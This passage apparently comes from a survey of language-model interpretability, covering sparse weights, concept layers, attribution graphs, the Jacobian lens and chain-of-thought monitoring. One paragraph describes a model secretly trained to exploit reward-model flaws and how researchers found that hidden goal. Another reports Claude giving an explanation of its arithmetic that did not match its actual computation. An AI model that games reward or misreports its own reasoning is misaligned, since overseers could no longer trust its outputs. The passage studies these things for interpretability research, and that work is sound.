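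The search didn't require guessing in advance what the groups would do, so it is a useful reply to Nanda. But it finds groups that often work together in ordinary text from encyclopedias, educational websites and mathematics, whereas the combination he worries about might occur only once in a billion prompts.

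## Language models built to be readable: sparse weights and concept layers

The image network that Cammarata retrained became easier to read because of improvements other researchers had made for different reasons. Some researchers redesign language models specifically to make them readable. The designers of the models below changed how the neurons respond, removed most of the connections, or added a layer of named concepts just before the output, but none of these models reasons with rules.

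### Clearer neurons in 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of Anthropic's language models, which is the formula that turns a neuron's sum into its activation. Their version is called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger shares. SoLU multiplies each neuron's sum by its share. If three neurons have sums of 5, 1 and 1, their activations are about 4.82, 0.02 and 0.02. If all three sums are 2, each activation is about 0.67. SoLU therefore favours features represented by a single neuron over features spread across several.

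In blinded experiments, people who looked briefly at neurons found a clear meaning in substantially more of them when the model used SoLU. According to *Softmax Linear Units*, the change reduced performance little, if at all. But the researchers also found evidence of superposition, and they warned that SoLU might make some features clearer by hiding others. In the example above, the three neurons at 0.67 are weaker than before but still active. If a later layer scales them up, the network can still use a feature spread across all three, and that feature may now be harder to find.

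A forum summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, compares this danger to that of saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an input a network supposedly relies on. Many researchers found these maps convincing before they proved less reliable than they looked. A higher count of clear neurons is weak evidence if nobody has checked what the unclear ones do.

### Training with most weights at zero

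Three years later, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers to predict Python code while keeping nearly all their weights at zero. They measured how much of a network each task needs instead of counting clear neurons. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then exchange information with only a few others, so the network has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

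The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. The program gave an on-off switch to every neuron and every channel (one of the numbers that layers pass to each other), then learned which switches to turn off to keep both the error and the number of remaining parts low. It fixed each switched-off part at its average value over ordinary code, so that part no longer carried information about the particular input. The remaining parts had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86% in a typical case.

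The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect its parts. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model, which has almost no zero weights. The two predicted code about equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at the same error on the tasks. The models' performance needs to match because a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply by doing less.

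They also tried the reverse, removing a circuit's few parts and leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance on the task collapsed. This partly addresses the worry about SoLU, because a second copy of the mechanism hidden elsewhere should have preserved performance.

### How the network closes a string

In Python, a piece of text can begin with a double or a single quotation mark, and it must end with the same kind. After `print("hello`, for example, the model should close with a double mark. It does so in four steps:

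1. Two neurons in the first layer read the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. At the end of the text, an attention step has to decide which earlier position to take information from. It uses the first neuron as its guide, so it concentrates on the opening mark.
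3. The attention step copies the value of the second neuron from that position to the end of the text.
4. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

To use invented numbers, suppose the second neuron gives +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for everything else. If 90% of the attention goes to the opening mark, the value arriving at the end is +0.9 or −0.9, which is enough to choose between the two marks.

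The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, where a node is each place a neuron or channel reads or writes. It is about as easy to follow as the three loan rules, and it covers every string in the task, whereas a MYCIN trace covers one consultation. Nobody designed the circuit or programmed in a definition of a quotation mark.

The explanation is complete only for this task. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the network uses nine of them to close strings. Gao and colleagues also found that only some of the circuit's nodes had exactly one meaning in ordinary code.

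### A mistake predicted from the circuit

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects each opening bracket, averages the detector's values over the preceding text, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The simplified circuit has seven nodes and four connections.

Averaging over tokens is an unreliable way to count brackets, because the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer list. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They also made it add an extra bracket to a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment beforehand.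 Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long nested lists.

These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's size because they concern inputs the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit. An engineer could use the same explanation to decide which code needs a second check.

The researchers chose tasks that looked simple and worked out only three circuits by hand, each of which took about a day. The bracket circuit is also not isolated, since its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out of the summary have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task. They also say that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces parts with values from other inputs instead of holding them at their average value.

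### Bigger models, single weights and the cost of zeros

When Gao and colleagues kept a model's total size fixed and set more of its weights to zero, its circuits got smaller but it predicted code less well. When they instead made the model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both its predictions and its interpretability improved. In the larger model, the same number of connections is spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer of them. The team has not managed to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

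*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It covers OpenAI's coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed its tests, far more than in the dense ones. Zeros should be left out of this share because they need no explanation, and in a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000, counting them would make at least 99.9% of the weights "explained". A related abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, describes an automated method that uses a language model to test weights on the full range of training text. This helps because a neuron in the quotation circuit may do something else in other code.

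Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the units that can handle scattered numbers. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially built chips couldn't close the gap completely, because each scattered weight needs its own route to the part of the chip that uses it.

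The researchers conclude that nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. They would like to train readable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models.

### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense model that people already use. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one and connecting the two with *bridges*, placed before each attention step and each layer of neurons. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations at that point into activations of the sparse model, and back.

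Training rewards accurate translations between the sparse and dense models. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions when one model does the first part of the computation and the other finishes it. If this works well, the sparse model reaches the same answers as the dense model through similar intermediate steps.

The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave it a string that began with a double quotation mark. They edited the sparse model's channel for quote type as if the mark were single, then translated the edit into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second task, a line that begins with "while" should end in a colon, but one that begins with "return" should not. Editing the corresponding channel made the dense model more likely to add a colon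 after "return True", though the effect was smaller.

Both changes had the intended effect, so the sparse channels correspond to something the dense model uses. This doesn't show that the dense model's whole circuit looks like the sparse one, because a dense model could store the type of quotation mark in the same place and still use a more complicated method to choose the closing mark. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

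### A layer of named concepts

Adding a concept layer takes much less compute, and the designer names the concepts in advance. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, used such layers to classify and generate text. They report that their classifiers matched and sometimes outperformed ordinary models. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) put a concept layer in a language model that writes protein sequences. But *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that such layers often reduce accuracy because they can discard useful information that the list of concepts doesn't cover.

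The company Guide Labs tried to solve this problem in Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how the company built it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company first needed a list of concepts that covered most of what people write about. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to passages from 6.6 million documents, and a program grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, including topics, tones and styles. Another model then labelled the training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens, with those concepts.

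Steerling is a diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens a block at a time instead of always writing the next one. Just before the output, its concept layer divides the transformer's result into three parts: the known concepts from the list, roughly 100,000 unknown concepts that the model develops during training, and a residual for whatever is left. Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1 and a direction that raises or lowers the scores of particular words. The score of a possible word y is

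score(y) = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual,

where each known concept i contributes its strength kᵢ multiplied by its effect on that word, Kᵢ · W_y.

Suppose the text is about a football match and the next word might be "goal". If the concept "football" has a strength of 0.9 and an effect of 4 on "goal", it contributes 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the word's score. A concept for sports reporting contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the unknown concepts contribute 1.5 and the residual 0.8, the total score is 6.2. Setting "football" to zero in this layer lowers it to exactly 2.6. These numbers are invented, but the program can do the same calculation for any word Steerling writes.

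### The part without names

The program calculates the residual by subtracting the known and unknown concepts from the transformer's result, so the three parts always add up to exactly that result. The same would be true if someone divided an ordinary network's output using directions picked at random, because the residual would make up the difference. The explanation is useful only if the residual is small and the concepts mean what their names suggest. Training therefore pushes the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss, and it randomly switches off parts of the residual so that the model can't depend on it.

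Madsen and colleagues report that the known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, leaving 12.4% for the residual. An earlier announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), says "over 84%". Neither figure shows how much passes through the named concepts, as two invented predictions make clear:

| Contribution to the score | First word | Second word |
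|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Unknown concepts | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Residual | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share from all concepts | 87% | 87% |
| Share from known concepts | 63% | 6% |

A person could learn a good deal from the known concepts behind the first word but almost nothing from those behind the second.

Unknown concepts can still be understandable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode text. But people had to find these meanings after training, as researchers do with neurons in an ordinary network. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* therefore goes too far in claiming that the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

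The company's accounts of the residual also differ. The announcement says that removing it from the finished model only slightly changes the results of several tests. Madsen and colleagues say they kept it because a smaller trial model did considerably worse without it. Both could be true, since the effect may depend on the test and on whether the model was trained with a residual.

### Whether the names fit

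In a blind test covering 34 of the known concepts, eight people saw words typical of each concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. Names chosen by Guide Labs' system averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names suggested by other people and 2.72 for the closest wrong answers. In this small sample, then, the system was good at naming groups of words. Earlier in the study, people judged 17% of the word lists too incoherent to name.

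Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's name matches the words that the concept promotes most strongly, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A name can match those words without describing everything the model uses the concept for. The researchers acknowledge, for example, that leakage could give a concept called "sports" hidden information about gender.

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that the concepts might look meaningful without causing the output. This objection is only partly right, because each concept's contribution is one of the numbers added up in the final score. But a person who wants a football article usually wants the model to write differently from the start, which takes more than changing that final sum.

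Madsen and colleagues tested this by adding a concept's direction in earlier layers as well. They tried 72 concepts on a late version from the main training run, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2. Adding the direction brought out the concept slightly more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 compared with 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 compared with 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the direction. They attributed this to the absence of such changes in the model's training, and added a training phase that included them.

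The concept layer holds only about 4% of Steerling's weights. It can show that the concept "football" raised the score of "goal", but not how the transformer before it identified football as the topic. DeepProbLog has the same gap, because its trace begins after a network has classified the digits. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

### What Steerling costs

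All the figures for Steerling's performance come from Guide Labs. In its announcement, the company says that Steerling has a higher average score than LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two models from 2023, although it took less computing to train. Madsen and colleagues report that its average score is within about 10% of those of similar open models trained with two to 16 times as much computing. These comparisons can't show how much the concept layer itself reduces performance, because the models also differ in their training data and in how they generate text.

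A fairer comparison uses smaller models that Guide Labs trained on the same data with and without the layer. Guide Labs found that the layer had a small effect on how performance improves with computing, and that the penalty didn't grow with model size. The layer also makes up a smaller share of the weights in bigger models. Its share is about 89% in a model with ten million weights, which is one reason results from the smallest models are hard to apply to large ones.

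Steerling also had problems unrelated to its concept layer. After its main training, it scored 29.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Madsen and colleagues attribute the low score to a schedule that hid too much of the training text. A short trial of further training on a better mixture of data raised the score to 41.6%.

The computing figures also leave out the work of creating the list of concepts and labeling the training text, which Guide Labs had to do before the model could learn from them. A subject missing from the list can affect the output only through the unnamed parts. Outsiders can examine the finished model, but Guide Labs did not release the training code with it, which makes the comparisons harder to repeat.

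Sparse weights and concept layers both reveal something that an ordinary language model doesn't show directly, so a designer can improve interpretability without writing rules. Sparse weights make a model's internal steps clearer, but they require at least 100 times as much computing as an ordinary model. Steerling's concept layer adds much less computing, though it mostly explains the last step.

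It may also be possible to find small circuits without redesigning the model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary language model's computations can be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and they used this to build a method for tracing circuits through the neurons of trained models. If such methods work well enough on large models, it will be hard to justify paying 100 times as much for a sparse model, though people will still need to understand what the neurons in each circuit do.

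## Tracing reasoning in a production language model: Claude 3.5 Haiku

OpenAI and Guide Labs trained new models designed to be readable. Researchers at Anthropic instead studied a model that customers were already using, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024 as its lightweight model. They published two papers on it in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the findings.

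The method produces an *attribution graph*, a map of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. The graph serves the same purpose as a MYCIN trace, but the researchers have to reconstruct Claude's steps instead of reading them from a record made as the program ran.

### A readable stand-in for the neurons

The researchers started from the view that a language model's neurons are often too polysemantic to serve as readable steps, which Cammarata now disputes. They therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, that replaces the neurons with 30 million features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so it can take the layer's place.

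Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The imitation of layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over every layer k up to ℓ,

where a_k lists the feature activations at layer k, and the weights W_{k→ℓ} determine what those features add to layer ℓ. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and active features. On average, about 235 of the 30 million features are active for each token.

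The imitation isn't exact, so for each prompt the researchers add *error nodes*, which hold whatever the features missed. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine where the model takes information from, and keep them fixed. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly the same results as Claude on that prompt. As with the residual in Steerling, this match is guaranteed by construction, so it doesn't show that the features are good.

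Fixing the attention patterns reduces the links between features to multiplication and addition. Each feature adds its activation times a weight to the features it links to, and a feature becomes active if its total is high enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a Texas feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a feature for naming capitals, and 0.3 from an error node. Its total is 2.6, and more than half comes from the Texas feature.

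A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. A person then labels the features by looking at texts that activate them, and groups features that play the same role.

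This analysis describes the stand-in, which might reach the same answer as Claude in a different way. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis. They suppress or add groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. They chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

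### From Dallas to Austin

Claude correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or it could have learned that "Dallas" and "capital" often go with "Austin".

The graph contains two routes to "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other links Dallas directly to Austin.

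When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

The most convincing test replaced the features for Texas with those for California. To find the California features, the researchers made another graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't American states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

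A symbolic program could store the same two facts and print both steps. Nobody programmed these facts into Claude 3.5 Haiku or told it to chain them, but the researchers found a step that they labeled "Texas". When they changed it, the model gave the answer they would expect if the label was right. By contrast, the symbols in DeepProbLog's traces didn't always have the right meanings, even though the designers had named them in advance.

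### Two routes to 95

Claude's method for adding 36 and 59 is less familiar. The graph shows two main paths that run in parallel:

- One path works with approximate sizes. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path works with last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for that combination, and from there to "the sum ends in 5".

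The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the paths together give the right answer. Neither path carries a 1 from the ones to the tens.

Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly identified which path mattered but couldn't be used to predict the exact answer. Ameisen and colleagues report this mismatch and warn against reading too much into such exact results.

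The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in an addition table, and the architecture helps to explain why the model needs an entry like this. A feature adds up what it receives from each number, so its total for the numbers a and b has the form u(a) + v(b). It follows that

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

Suppose a feature is meant to detect sums of 5, so both totals on the left are above its threshold. At least one total on the right must then be above it too, and the feature will wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers, so the architecture makes an intermediate step necessary, but the researchers had to look inside the trained model to find out what that step was.

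The same feature is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, the model predicts the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described the method schools teach, saying it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. MYCIN's explanations couldn't go wrong in this way, because they came from its record of the rules it had applied.

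Addition also gave the researchers a rare chance to check their feature labels. They plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that they had mislabelled several features when they had only example texts to go on. For example, they had thought that the feature for "6 plus 9" detected any sum ending in 5. Nobody can make such a plot for a feature that responds to harmful requests, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to notice.

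### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7% in reproducing the outputs of the neuron layers. Such errors can build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues also let a stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer model run without corrections, and it chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. (They had left out the easiest cases, where the original was more than 80% confident.)

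For some prompts, the errors hide the computation the researchers want to trace. In one test, they asked Claude for password-stealing software, with the request's spelling and capitalization scrambled, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

Keeping the attention patterns fixed also means that the graphs show what information moved from one word to another, but not why. For example, Claude correctly chose (B) 1945 when asked which year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like this.

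The features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. So people have to group features by hand, which takes time and may lose information.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, reports that interpreting a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so at three hours per graph, a 200-token answer would take 600 hours, although neighbouring tokens probably have much in common.

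An incomplete graph can still help answer a useful question. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores a chatbot's answers. One flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing it and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. Lindsey and colleagues already knew about the hidden goal, which made it easier to find than one that nobody suspects.

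### When a simpler tool does better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was less satisfied with sparse features. In March 2025 it reported an attempt to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. A linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of a model's activations, did better than detectors that used the autoencoder's features, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

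Later that year the team, which Nanda leads, moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now prefers practical problems where it can measure progress, and it tries simple methods first.

The comparison tests how well features work as detectors, not whether they help people understand a model. Training a probe requires labelled examples of the thing to be detected, while a sparse autoencoder can suggest features nobody had thought of. But the result does count against the idea that an autoencoder lists everything a model represents, since the list is incomplete if a weighted sum of the activations can detect something the features miss.

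### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method for studying a model directly, without a stand-in. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look inside a model for words that it is in a position to write but isn't writing. They applied the method mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and repeated the main results on two other Claude models.

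They call their tool the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list just before the output. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ would change the final list, at the same position in the text or any later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. It is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from whatever a particular sentence happens to require.

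To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activations by J_ℓ and apply the model's output weights, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the labels. These labels come from the activations' effect on the model's words, so nobody has to guess them from examples.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens reading in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. As Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

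Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, swapping that step produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses the middle step to compute the answer, and that the effect doesn't just come from some "8" in the direction for "spider".

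The researchers also tested whether a concept has the same effect wherever the model uses it. They replaced "France" with "China" inside the model for prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and each answer changed to match China. Results were less consistent across a wider range of concepts. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

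### What the lens leaves out

Only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a few of them the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

The J-space is small but important. The researchers found the activations that represent a hidden middle step without using the lens, then divided them into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, although that part held only about 10% to 15% of the variation. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space.

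Other tasks barely depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
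| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the readings for every task. Only the swap showed that it affected the answer when the model had to name the language or reason about it, but not when the model simply continued writing. The word's presence in the readings therefore did not explain the model's fluent Spanish.

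Some information that the model uses does not appear in the lens's readings. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of equal width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, so it must have kept track of their length. The lens showed no numbers until the researchers asked how long a line was.

They also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a range of layers. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

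These findings may help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described the wrong method for 36 + 59. If a model can report only what passes through a small part of its activations, it may have no access to the rest of its arithmetic. The researchers didn't test that example, though, and the older model may work differently.

The lens also has gaps. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings in the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The poor results for number words could mean that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens uses the wrong directions for them. It doesn't show what led the model to "spider" or which weights turned "spider" into "8", both of which attribution graphs are meant to trace. But outsiders can try the lens easily. *J-Space*, an explanation published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

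### A fair comparison needs equal ability

Attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens still leave most of a language model unexplained. Some defenders of neural networks argue that a hand-built system of equal ability might be even harder to study, so this gap doesn't show that people should have built something else.

They point out that every attempt to reach general intelligence without huge numbers of simple connected units has failed so far. Animals became smarter largely by growing more neurons, and neural networks outperformed hand-built programs for translation and image recognition within a few years. If intelligence needs such units, they say, matrices are a convenient form for them. In that form, the units all do the same few operations in a fixed order, whereas brain cells fire at irregular times and are hard to measure.

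Their most important point is that the difficulty of interpretation comes from the subject matter, not the matrices. People use language to discuss everything that exists and much that doesn't. Any system that predicts text as well as a large language model has to represent all of this, whether in weights, rules or probabilities. The same would apply to a learned network of causes and effects. A textbook example looks clear because it has five boxes and a person named each one, but a network that covered the world might have billions of unnamed boxes.

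One objection is that this argument undermines itself. Interpretability researchers assume that a network's computation has a simpler description that people can understand. If it does, why not write that description directly? The usual answer is that a description can exist without anyone being able to find it. Many neural networks can be converted into decision trees that give identical answers, but the trees can be enormous, and a program that learns trees from data might never discover them. This is a good answer for decision trees but a weaker one for human programmers, who wrote good rules for evaluating chess positions long before networks replaced them.

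Critics also doubt that the subject matter explains all of the difficulty. Training doesn't favor networks that are easy to interpret, so it may add complications, such as superposition, that the task doesn't require. Gao and colleagues' coding models support this view. The sparse and dense versions had the same subject matter and similar ability, but the sparse one was easier to interpret.

Designers can also choose a structure that limits what each part does. They could keep a system's knowledge of the world separate from its goals and let only certain information pass between them. A chatbot written entirely as ordinary code might have a list of facts that includes "penguins live in Antarctica". If someone changed "Antarctica" to "Canada" in that entry, penguins would appear in the chatbot's poems about Canada and disappear from its poems about Antarctica. The researchers did something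 similar in Claude when they swapped Texas for California, but the change applied to one prompt at a time, and they had to find the right features first.

People can maintain large programs, such as game engines that simulate physical objects and film studio software that models how light forms an image. No single person understands all the code, but each part has a purpose that someone can look up. These programs are the best evidence that a symbolic system can be both large and readable, but they cover subjects with well-understood rules, which everyday language lacks.

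If a neural model and a symbolic one did equally well on the same broad range of tasks, including conversation, translation and programming, an experiment could settle which one people understand better. Two equally skilled teams, one for each system, would get the same number of hours. Each team would have to predict how its system responds to unusual inputs, find a planted fault, and correct it without damaging anything else. Their scores could be compared without first agreeing on a definition of interpretability.

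The symbolic side currently has no system to enter, because no program made of explicit rules comes close to the general ability of Claude 3.5 Haiku or its successors. A hybrid that uses a language model for the hard parts wouldn't be a fair entry, because the team would have to explain the language model too. Smaller contests are possible, such as one between a hand-written chess program and a network weakened to the same level. In modular addition, the symbolic side would win easily with a one-line program. But these results couldn't show how readable a rule-based program would be if it had enough rules to hold a conversation.

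## Reasoning written out in text: chain of thought

The Jacobian lens recovers a few of the intermediate results that a language model holds in its activations. Results that a model writes down can be read directly. Before answering a hard question, most current models write intermediate reasoning in ordinary text, called a chain of thought. It is the closest thing a neural network has to a MYCIN trace, and it exists partly because of the architecture.

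### Why a transformer has to write

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can do before it produces the next token. Suppose there are numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box, and the question is where someone ends up after opening ten boxes, using the number in each to find the next. Suppose also that each layer of a small transformer can open one box.

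With four layers, the network gets as far as the fourth box. It can't send that result back to its first layer, even when it processes later tokens, because activations only move upwards. But it can write the number of the next box as a token, which its first layer reads in the next pass. The network then opens four more boxes, so it finishes in three passes, writing two box numbers along the way.

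*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models have to think out loud on hard tasks, which gives people a chance, though a fragile one, to check their reasoning for an intention to misbehave.

Some tasks need fewer layers than they seem to. In the box problem, the first layer could simultaneously look up where every box leads. The second could combine these results to find where two steps lead from each box, the third four steps, and the fourth eight. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies this general kind of shortcut, and its abstract reports that transformers can work out whether two points in a web of links are connected if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. But Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that computer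 scientists believe other problems, including some kinds of planning, have no such shortcut.

### Counting the unwritten steps

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the argument into a measure called *opaque serial depth*. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret.

To calculate it, they break the model down into a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. The depth of a function f is

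Depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute f, of the longest path through the circuit.

The circuit's size may grow only as a fixed power of the number of weights. Without this limit, a table listing the answer to every possible input could count as a shallow circuit. Someone then marks the values that people can interpret, and the count restarts at each of them. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is probably impossible in practice, so the researchers calculate upper limits from circuits they can write down.

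Their toy example is a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output:

1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and sets negative results to zero (one step), which makes 2.
2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (one step), adds the four products (two steps, because two pairs can be added at once) and sets negative results to zero (one step), which makes 4.
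3. The output multiplies four values by weights (one step) and adds them (two steps), which makes 3.

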